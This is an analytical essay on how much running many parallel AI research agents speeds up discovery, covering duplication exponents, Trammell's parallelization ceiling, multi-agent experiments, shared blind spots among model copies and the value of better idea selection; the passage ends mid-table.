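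A funder can also work out how many searchers are worth paying for. The Nth searcher raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^(N−1), which is 0.1 percentage points for the first searcher and 0.04 for the thousandth. If a solution is worth $1 million and each searcher costs $100, it pays to add searchers up to about 2,300, which gives a 90% chance of success.

Nobody knows p, and it varies between problems. If p is 0.001 for half of a field's open problems and zero for the rest, 1,000 copies solve 32% of all the problems and 10,000 copies solve 50%. Running another 10,000 copies would solve almost none of the remaining problems.

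When a search has many solutions, a larger group can keep finding new ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. A team of 45 AI agents with a shared forum, running the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Independent agents, each told where to look, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The team kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it had not yet run out of flaws to find.

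This comparison makes teamwork look better than it was. The independent agents had to search within the core directories, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Anthropic considers the methods largely complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common, but those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found.

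### Finding the best idea

In many design problems almost everyone can find something that works, and what matters is the quality of the best idea. Suppose that each searcher's idea has a random value drawn from the same distribution. The best of N ideas then depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly ideas become rarer as their value rises:

- With a normal distribution, the best idea is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. This approximation is somewhat too high at realistic values of N.
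- With an exponential distribution, the best idea grows like ln N.
- With a Pareto distribution, where the share of ideas worth more than x is proportional to x^(−a), the best idea grows like N^(1/a).

| Searchers (N) | Normal: standard deviations above the mean | Exponential: multiples of the mean | Pareto with a = 2: multiples of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
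| 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 89 |

With an exponential tail, ideas become ten times rarer for every 2.3 units of extra value, so each tenfold increase in searchers adds 2.3 units to the value of the best idea. With a normal tail, each extra unit of value makes ideas rarer by a larger factor than the one before, so each tenfold increase adds less than the last. With the Pareto tail in the table, ideas worth twice as much are always four times as rare, so each tenfold increase multiplies the value of the best idea by about 3.2.

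Past work can help show which tail a field has. If it includes groups of ten designs and groups of 100, the best of 100 should be about 3.1 times as good as the best of ten under the Pareto distribution, but only 1.8 times as good under the exponential. The comparison needs a measure of value on which "twice as good" is meaningful, such as the energy a battery stores.

Economists have used this mathematics to explain long-run growth. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Samuel Kortum (1997) treated research as a series of random draws in which only a technique better than the current best counts. If the distribution of draws has a Pareto tail, a research workforce that grows at a steady rate produces steady exponential growth in productivity, whereas with an exponential tail, the growth rate of productivity would decline.

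In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2023) showed that growth can be exponential even with thin tails if new ideas are combinations of old ones. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. With exponential tails, the best of a million recipes is worth about 14 times the average and the best of a trillion about 28 times, so doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the value of the best recipe.

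In this model, adding searchers helps much less than adding ingredients. If a group has already evaluated a million recipes, making the group 10,000 times larger raises the value of its best recipe from about 14 to about 24 times the average, a 1.6-fold gain. When the distribution of recipe values has a thin tail, large gains require an enormous number of evaluations, which AI can perform only where evaluating a combination takes almost no resources. Where each combination needs a laboratory test, the gain depends on how many tests can be run. The table also assumes that a group can always identify its best idea, and the gain is smaller if it can't.

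### Projects whose steps build on each other

*Serial depth* is the number of steps in a project that must wait for the result of an earlier step, and it sets a minimum duration for the project. If there are twenty such steps and each takes a week, the project takes at least twenty weeks, however large N is.

More searchers help only if some steps would otherwise need several attempts. Suppose a project has twenty steps that must be done in order, and each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with probability 0.1. One searcher needs ten weeks per step on average, or 200 weeks in total. Ten searchers attempting each step in parallel need about 31 weeks, and 100 need just over 20. Even 10,000 searchers need 20 weeks because each step takes at least a week, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

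A team can sometimes get below the minimum by running possible next experiments before the current result arrives. Suppose each week's experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome leads to a different next experiment. The team can run the current experiment and all three possible successors together, completing two steps in one week with four experiments. Covering seven steps at once takes 1,093 experiments and would cut the twenty weeks to three, but covering all twenty takes about 1.7 billion. This approach also fails when a step needs something the previous step produced, such as a trained model or a cell line.

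*Athanor* (2026) describes a 104-hour campaign in which AI agents ran experiments on further training existing models. The agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning. Instant reasoning would have saved at most that 3.6%, unless it also helped the agents choose better experiments.

Serial steps can also limit how fast AI improves itself. If each round of improvement took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds would take only ten times as long as the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a minimum time per round as particularly likely. Each round could still improve the AI after reaching that minimum, but rounds would stop getting shorter.

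### The duplication exponent

Growth economists usually summarise the returns to parallel research with a single exponent, L. If N is the number of researchers relative to the starting number, the rate of progress is proportional to N^L, with L at most 1. L is below 1 when duplicated work, or anything else, makes a larger group less productive per person. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as a possible "parallelization penalty", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same formula.

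| L | Speed-up from 10,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 631 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 16 |

With an exponent of L = 0.5, making a group 100 times larger speeds up progress tenfold. The exponent may apply to people alone or to people together with their equipment. The 2025 paper applies it to labour and research computing power combined, so using its exponent for extra AI copies alone would overstate their effect.

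The historical record does not determine L. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that in data on the whole economy, L is hard to separate from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In the paper's model, the long-run growth rate of technology is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by L/β, where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If research effort grows 4% a year and technology grows 1.25%, L/β must be about 0.31. L = 1 with β = 3.2 fits, and so does L = 0.5 with β = 1.6. But a sudden 10,000-fold increase in researchers would at first speed up progress 10,000-fold if L = 1 and 100-fold if L = 0.5.

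There is also little reason to expect L to stay the same as N grows. In the exponential example above, the exponent that best describes a small increase in N falls from about 0.35 when N is 10 to about 0.10 when N is 10,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests another reason, which it credits to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers may first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving the rest for later arrivals.

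### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

If L is constant and above zero, enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. The factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers work on it with today's tools, because they have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

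If one team of engineers needs a year to double a factory's productivity, doing it in ten minutes requires a 52,560-fold speed-up. An exponent of L = 0.5 implies that about 2.8 billion such teams could achieve this. An exponent estimated from modest changes in the number of researchers may be accurate within that range and still give absurd results far outside it.

Trammell therefore adds another input, *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. In the factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes in parallel. In AI research, software for coordinating teams of agents has the same role. The effective research input is the scarcer of two things: research effort and the technology for dividing, carrying out, coordinating and combining the work.

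In a simple version of the rule, progress is proportional to min(N, C)^L, where C is the largest number of researchers who can work usefully with current tools. With L = 0.5 and C = 1,000, 10,000 copies would speed up progress by a factor of about 32, compared with 100 without the cap. Another 90,000 copies would add nothing until the tools improved. Real returns would probably diminish more gradually.

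Trammell thinks that parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, so researchers were normally the scarce input. If so, past data contain little information about the limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. AI could reach that limit quickly, because the number of AI researchers can grow much faster than any human workforce has.

The ceiling matters most for forecasts in which AI research feeds on itself. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In standard models this loop accelerates without limit if algorithm quality has historically grown faster than the research inputs behind it. Trammell agrees that there will be no such explosion on fixed inputs if algorithm quality has grown more slowly. If it has grown faster, the outcome also depends on how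 quickly parallelization technology improves, and he distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs. The standard result holds, and progress explodes.
2. It improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general. Progress still explodes, but more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not accelerate indefinitely.

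To compare the three cases numerically, suppose that annual improvement is proportional to effective research input, that each doubling of algorithm quality quadruples the available research effort, and that the first doubling takes a year. The cases then differ in how much each doubling raises the ceiling C, assuming the ceiling is already binding in cases 2 and 3.

| Case | Increase in C per doubling of quality | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
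|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold or more | 1/2 | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 3-fold | 2/3 | 2.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 | 2-fold | the same | 5 years | 10 years |

Over five doublings, case 2 takes only about eight months longer than case 1, while case 3 takes more than twice as long. A forecast covering a few years therefore depends mainly on whether the ceiling rises faster than technology in general. The example ignores ideas becoming harder to find and any minimum time per round, both of which would lengthen the later doublings.

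Unlimited chips would not remove the ceiling on what parallel search can achieve. Trammell considers the suggestion that a company could run every possible AI experiment at once and pick the best result. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, too many to store in any structure that light could cross in the age of the universe. More realistic research still includes serial computations, which need faster chips, and someone has to coordinate the thinking.

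The weakness of Trammell's argument is that nobody has measured the ceiling. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would record how much progress each group makes in a fixed period, find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and see how that point moves with better coordination tools. Fixing the period helps separate the limits of parallel work from the problem getting harder over time. Trammell has also suggested studying past improvements to NanoGPT training to see which depend on one another, since those probably had to come in order, while the rest could have come at the same time.

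### Experiments that vary the number of agents

OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem in mathematics. In an interview after that result, in September 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that there was not yet very good science on teams of that size (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*). He said that parallel agents are less efficient than one agent that thinks for longer, because no single agent has the whole context, but that they are useful because nobody wants to wait three years for an answer.

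An experiment with robots comes closest to the one Trammell proposes. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave each AI agent its own robot and asked teams of one, four and eight agents to develop control software for the same task. Each agent tested its own hypotheses and could copy successful methods from the others. Eight agents took about two hours to learn to push a T-shaped block into position, compared with about five hours for one agent. They took about 40 minutes to learn to insert pins into narrow holes, compared with more than an hour and a half for one agent.

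An eightfold increase in team size gave speed-ups of about 2.5 and at least 2.25, which correspond to L of about 0.4. Token use rose much faster than the time fell, and agents in larger teams spent more time summarising each other's work while their robots stood idle. Because each added agent came with its own robot, the experiment measured the combined effect of more searchers and more experimental capacity. Eight agents sharing one robot would probably have had a smaller speed-up.

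Small teams can also appear to help for reasons largely unrelated to parallel work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to as many as 20 others. Each built a complete program, which was scored with hidden tests. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

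On one hard task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. But a single agent reached 75% when it was given one more sentence of instructions, to examine the original program's behaviour before starting, so the helpers' advantage had come mostly from more checking. With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% and helpers added only two percentage points. Comparing a large team with a poorly instructed single agent will therefore overstate the value of adding agents.

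Results also depend on how well a given model works in a group. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, using five different models. As teams grew, a smaller share of proposed code changes made it into the final program, and the share fell steeply for the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because their agents kept out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial joint work. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so the experiment measures coordination rather than useful output.

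When agents answer questions and see each other's answers, extra agents often add almost no information. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 30, mostly running small open models. They estimated how many independent agents a team of N is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. If ρ stays at 0.5, no team has an effective size above two independent agents. If ρ falls as the team grows, the effective size can keep rising. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 agents that debated gave as much variety as 1.8 independent agents, while 30 that only reconsidered their own answers gave as much as about six. Measurements on teams of up to five predicted the results for 30 with an average error of at most 12%, so running a small pilot first can reveal a low limit on effective size.

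Adding agents can even reduce performance. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes NTT research in which each agent saw only part of a flag and the group had to name the country. Teams ranged from 4 to 128 agents, and accuracy peaked at 16. In one run, 16 agents agreed on the right answer, while 64 split between two answers. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew as the square of their number. This growth would be expected if every agent reads every other agent's messages, since 10 agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500.

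These question-answering tasks are a poor model of research, where agents can try different things and build on what works. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared parallel agents with a single agent on a task close to Trammell's, improving a small language model's training. Three teams of agents worked in parallel on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer, and found seven improvements in 93 experiments. The single agent found none in 100. One of the seven only corrected for noise in the starting score, and the final difference in the model's error was about 0.5%, but the result suggests that parallel search can make better use of a fixed number of experiments by spreading them over more directions.

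The largest team in these experiments worked on a problem that divides well. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents later reproduced it in 28.7 hours, about nine times faster. If "dozens" means 50, the team was 20 times larger and L would be about 0.74. This is an unreliable measure of parallel returns because the second team also used a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas and a list of 60 statements to prove.

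The run is better evidence about the ceiling itself. In the earlier project, agents lost track of each other's work until the team moved to a platform that recorded which statements were ready to prove. When the researchers later put about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Separate machines and a shared database let them run 1,000 agents. Both changes are parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and the second raised the workable number of agents about tenfold.

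Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from data on agent teams that adding agents solves many problems faster but does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems they can solve. He argues that these gains in difficulty shrink quickly and may stop. This fits the first calculation above, where extra copies cannot help if p is zero. It is less clear how far the measured curves apply to larger teams of current models, since several come from old or small models and from tasks with a single short answer.

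### Whether AI copies are easier to coordinate

One objection is that L and C come from experience with people, who need years of training and spend much of their time in meetings. Trammell accepts that AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate. New copies can start with the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the same background information, they can share code and experiment logs directly, and they presumably won't leave to start a competitor.

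Developers also have a reason to train models for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that as tasks get longer, the benefits of working in parallel will become too large for developers to ignore. Differences between Anthropic's older and newer models suggest that coordination can improve quickly, although the newer models often achieved this by working separately.

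Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time jump in C, the number who can work together productively. Suppose C rises from 1,000 to 100,000. With L = 0.5 and enough copies, progress becomes ten times faster. If the number of copies then grows to a million, the extra 900,000 add nothing until the tools improve again. Sharing information also does not shorten experiments, and copies that start from the same information are more likely to have the same ideas.

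## Whether many AI copies have different ideas

Copies of a language model share the same weights, and operators often give them the same instructions. The simple formulas for parallel search assume independent searchers, so an estimate of the speed-up has to account for how similar the copies' ideas are.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a problem needs one particular approach, and there is an even chance that a given model family (one developer's models, with similar data and training) never proposes it. If the family can propose the approach, each copy does so with probability 0.01. The chance that at least one of N copies proposes it is then

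P = 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^N)

P can't exceed 50%, however large N becomes. A second family with an independent blind spot raises the limit to 75%, because the chance that both families miss the approach is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Different model families' blind spots are unlikely to be independent, since developers train on much of the same text. If each of two families has a blind spot with probability b, and the correlation between their blind spots is ρ, both miss the approach with probability b² + ρb(1 − b). With b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6 that is 40%, so the chance that any copy finds the approach is at most 60%. The table assumes that half the copies come from each family.

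| Copies in total | One family | Two families, ρ = 0.6 | Two independent families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 32% | 33% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 60% | 75% |

Variety matters much more in a large group of copies than in a small one, and in a large group it can even justify using a much weaker model. If the second family's blind spot is independent of the first's but its copies are only a tenth as likely to propose the approach, giving it half of 1,000 copies raises the chance of success from 50% to about 60%. Giving it half of 100 copies lowers the chance from 32% to 22%.

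Researchers could estimate ρ by running two model families many times on problems whose solutions appeared after both models were trained, then counting how many problems both families ever solve, how many only one solves, and how many neither solves.

### Similar answers within and between models

Most studies of variety use embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

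Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per model to each request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining models may therefore add little variety.

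Those numbers make the models look more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used responses from 43 of the same models to compare pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. The models did still converge to some extent. The original study's pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, and 90% of the metaphors for time included a river.

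People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human baseline, though Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, ran a test closer to research. They gave 102 papers in materials science and biology to 12 models from four developers, and asked each model ten times for a new hypothesis that would extend the paper. To count distinct hypotheses they used the Vendi score:

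V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of ideas. Ten identical ideas score 1 and ten completely unrelated ones score 10. In materials science, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9 on average, and ten from different models scored 3.6. In biology, the corresponding scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

Both studies used the same embedding model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas had a pairwise similarity of 0.70. Ten ideas with that similarity would score only about 3.2, so a score near three doesn't show that the ten hypotheses contained only three ideas. The 19% to 24% gain from mixing models is more informative, although some of it may reflect different writing styles.

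Bisht and colleagues give several reasons to expect the models' ideas to converge. The models learn from published literature that omits most failures, and developers then train them towards answers that human raters prefer. Developers also train some models on other models' output, which can pass on a bias that is invisible in any single output.

### AI research agents compared with human papers

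The largest comparison with human research is Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026). They grouped papers that cite similar earlier work into 155 research areas across 12 fields, and drew 11,520 sets of five related papers, published from 2020 to 2025, from these areas. Five language models, each working within five agent frameworks, used these sets as starting points to propose research ideas. The simplest framework was a single prompt. The others added rounds of self-criticism, discussion between agents or tournaments between hypotheses, and let the agents search for other papers available at the time. All five frameworks asked for novel ideas. The 232,800 runs produced 219,655 usable ideas.

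Tang and Yang used a language model to extract the research question and method from every idea and every human paper, to reduce differences in style, and then computed embeddings of the extracts. They defined breadth as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of embeddings in the same research area. They also measured how far ideas moved from their starting papers.

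| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score of the surrounding literature | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. Pairs of ideas from different models had an average distance of 0.570, about a third of the way to the human figure. Part of the difference in spread may come from the study design, because an idea that combines five related papers will tend to lie between them, whereas the human sample consisted of the starting papers themselves. The distance result has a similar problem, because the human papers in that comparison needed to cite only one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing.

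To test whether AI ideas covered new topics, Tang and Yang took the most frequent 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared among the ideas. The AI ideas covered fewer of these keywords than human follow-on papers did. This measures how well ideas anticipate popular research, so a good idea that nobody else pursued would not count. They also found that only 10.5% of AI ideas addressed a question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. They give no human figures for comparison with these percentages.

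The finding on high-impact areas is the weakest. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang scored each one by averaging the citation scores of the 20 most similar human papers. AI ideas scored 21% lower than human follow-on papers. But among human papers, this proxy has a correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own citations. Tang and Yang are also inconsistent about whether they scored the human follow-on papers the same way or by those papers' own citations.

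Mathematics was the only field with no significant gap in breadth or impact, although its AI ideas also stayed closer to the starting papers. Four of the five models were small open ones with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ran on only 2,400 cases. It matched human papers on the citation proxy but had the largest gap in breadth, so a stronger model does not necessarily produce more varied ideas.

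### Narrowing that comes from scientists' choices

Science can also narrow because of the problems scientists choose to apply AI to. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by Nature) identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Samples of the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests more isolated and overlapping work.

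The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not the share of topics that science as a whole lost, since AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. AI papers may look alike partly because their abstracts describe similar methods.

Language models cannot explain most of this narrowing. The data run from 1980 to 2025, and the most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional networks, which classify data and do not propose hypotheses. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding were almost unrelated to AI uptake, while data availability appeared to be a major factor. They do not claim to have fully established causation.

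Tang and Yang assigned the starting papers, so the agents could not move to data-rich fields. Their experiment therefore isolates the narrowing that comes from models having similar ideas. More varied models would help with that, but a field with little data needs new measurements before scientists can apply AI to it.

A third possible cause is that many scientists consult the same model. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews work on such "algorithmic monoculture" and describes the common prediction that these scientists' analytical choices will become more correlated.

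Simple before-and-after comparisons could make AI appear responsible for older trends. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*, found that the share of disruptive papers fell from 50% to 20% between 1965 and 2020, which they attribute to science rewarding solving problems over conceiving new ideas. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) offers evidence against narrowing, as it associates AI use with more novel combinations and more novel objects of study, depending on how researchers adopt it. Individual papers could become more novel even while scientists crowd into fewer areas.

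### Making the searchers differ

The most direct comparison of remedies comes from product design. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked for ideas for new college student products costing less than $50. They scored each set as 1 minus the average similarity between its ideas, using a different embedding model than the studies above did.

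| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four developers' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o told to draft ideas, then vary them | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, many ideas per session | 0.679 |
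| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The last row is closest to running many identical copies with no shared record, and it has by far the lowest score. When GPT-4o wrote many ideas in one session, it could see its earlier ideas and avoid them. This supports letting agents see what others have tried, but they also need to be told to try something different. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, agents that debated became more alike than agents that only reconsidered their own answers.

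Pooling *different models* worked well here, though the best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.756 without pooling. Together with the modest gains in Bisht and colleagues' test, this suggests that adding a second model family helps, but much less than adding an independent searcher would.

*Assigned approaches* also helped when they were relevant to the task. Constraints such as "the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope" helped much more than sonnets did. More eccentric personas moved the AI's ideas further from the students' ideas, but the AI's ideas still clustered. Repeatedly asking GPT-4o to make its ideas bolder backfired, because it added scents to many of the products.

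*Varied starting literature* produced the largest differences in Bisht and colleagues' data. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology. Much of that gain is to be expected, since different papers pose different problems. A fairer test would give each agent the same problem but different background reading. In Tang and Yang's experiment, the frameworks that let agents search for more papers moved ideas further from the starting papers but barely increased the breadth of the ideas.

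Trammell accepts that AI copies are now much less varied than people, and considers this a severe limitation. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. But he expects AI teams eventually to become more varied than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to alter than brains. Developers could fine-tune copies differently or let them learn from different experience.

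Training can broaden one model's output. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model to explore raised its coverage of seven research paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 is full coverage. But Trammell's argument also requires that copies with different training would have largely independent blind spots.

### Measuring duplication in a sample of ideas

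Embeddings are useful for sorting thousands of ideas, but a count of duplicates needs a judgment about content. One workable procedure is as follows:

1. Collect about 100 ideas for one problem, using the same models and instructions as the planned search.
2. Decide in advance when two ideas count as the same. For hypotheses, a reasonable rule is that one experiment would settle both.
3. Rewrite all the ideas in a common style, and ask experts to group them without knowing their source. Have two experts group some of the same ideas to check that they agree.
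4. Record the number of distinct ideas, the share taken by the commonest one and the number that appear only once.

Suppose 100 AI copies each propose one idea. One idea appears 40 times, ten appear four times each and 20 appear once, so the sample contains 31 distinct ideas. A standard estimate of the chance that the next idea will be new is the share of the sample made up of ideas seen only once. Here that is 20 out of 100, so another copy would have about a 20% chance of proposing a new idea.

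Diversity is false when embedding distances rise but the effective number of ideas does not. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure of variety more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8, while the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The most common idea's share fell somewhat, so the prompt had some effect on content, but far less than the embedding measure indicated. Another check is to rewrite all the ideas in a common style. When Terwiesch and colleagues did this, 80% to 90% of the diversity gap between people and GPT-4 remained, so most of the gap came from the ideas rather than the wording.

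Counting duplicates cannot reveal approaches that every AI copy misses, because they never enter the sample. Researchers can look for such approaches by collecting ideas from people or another model family and checking how many have a match among the AI ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the AI sample grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478, while the largest fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. In a related comparison with GPT-4, customers tended to be less willing to buy products based on student ideas that were further from the nearest AI idea.

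## Telling good ideas from bad ones

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn many possible ideas into usable form, more than by their ability to think of new ones. In his model, new ideas come from combining old ones. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million, so the number of combinations soon exceeds any steadily growing capacity to develop them. Jones built on this argument and treats the number of combinations as practically infinite and the ability to process them as the limit.

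Processing an idea includes choosing, testing and developing it, and AI can do some of this work too. If Weitzman is right, the gain from AI depends less on how many ideas it adds than on how well people and AI pick out the good ones.

### What better judgment is worth

Suppose a group has N ideas and can test only one. A judge, who may be a person or an AI model, scores them all, and the group tests the idea with the highest score. Let J be an idea's score and V its true value, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If both follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, then

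V = rJ + √(1 − r²) · e

Here e is the part of the value that the judge cannot detect. It averages zero at every score, including the winner's. The winner's expected score is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution, so its expected value is r times that maximum.

| Ideas (N) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 (perfect judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
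| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 2.31 | 3.85 |

If the correlation between an idea's score and its true value is r = 0.3, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises the expected value of the top-scoring idea from 0.75 to 1.16 standard deviations. Raising r to 0.6 with only 100 ideas gives 1.50. Reaching 1.50 with r = 0.3 would require about two million ideas. The top idea's score also tends to overstate its value. With 10,000 ideas and r = 0.3, the top score averages 3.85, but the true value of that idea averages only 1.16.

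Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley found the same pattern in drug development. Their paper *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) models laboratory tests and animal experiments as imperfect ways to pick out good drugs. A test's *predictive validity* is the correlation between its results and what happens in patients. When good candidates are rare, a 0.1 change in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even 100-fold change in the efficiency of brute-force screening. The formula above gives similar numbers. If r rises from 0.3 to 0.4, choosing from 100 candidates works as well as choosing from about 1,400 did before, and choosing from 1,000 works as well as choosing from about 75,000 did. Scannell and Bosley suggest that falling predictive validity helps explain why the cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became far more efficient.

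One way to raise r is to average several judges. If each has correlation r with the true value, and any two judges' scores have correlation c, then the average of k judges has correlation

r · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If ten judges' scores each have a correlation of r = 0.3 with the true quality of ideas, and their errors are independent, the correlation between any two judges' scores is c = 0.09 and the average of all ten has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality. If the judges share many of their mistakes, so that c = 0.5, the average reaches only 0.40, and adding more judges cannot raise it above about 0.42. Copies of one AI model are likely to share mistakes, so asking more copies for a score may help much less than asking a few independent experts.

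### How well people and models judge untested ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas that experts rate highly also produce better research. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an AI agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. For the follow-up, 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Most of these ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher received a random idea on a preferred topic, without knowing its source, and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

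| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
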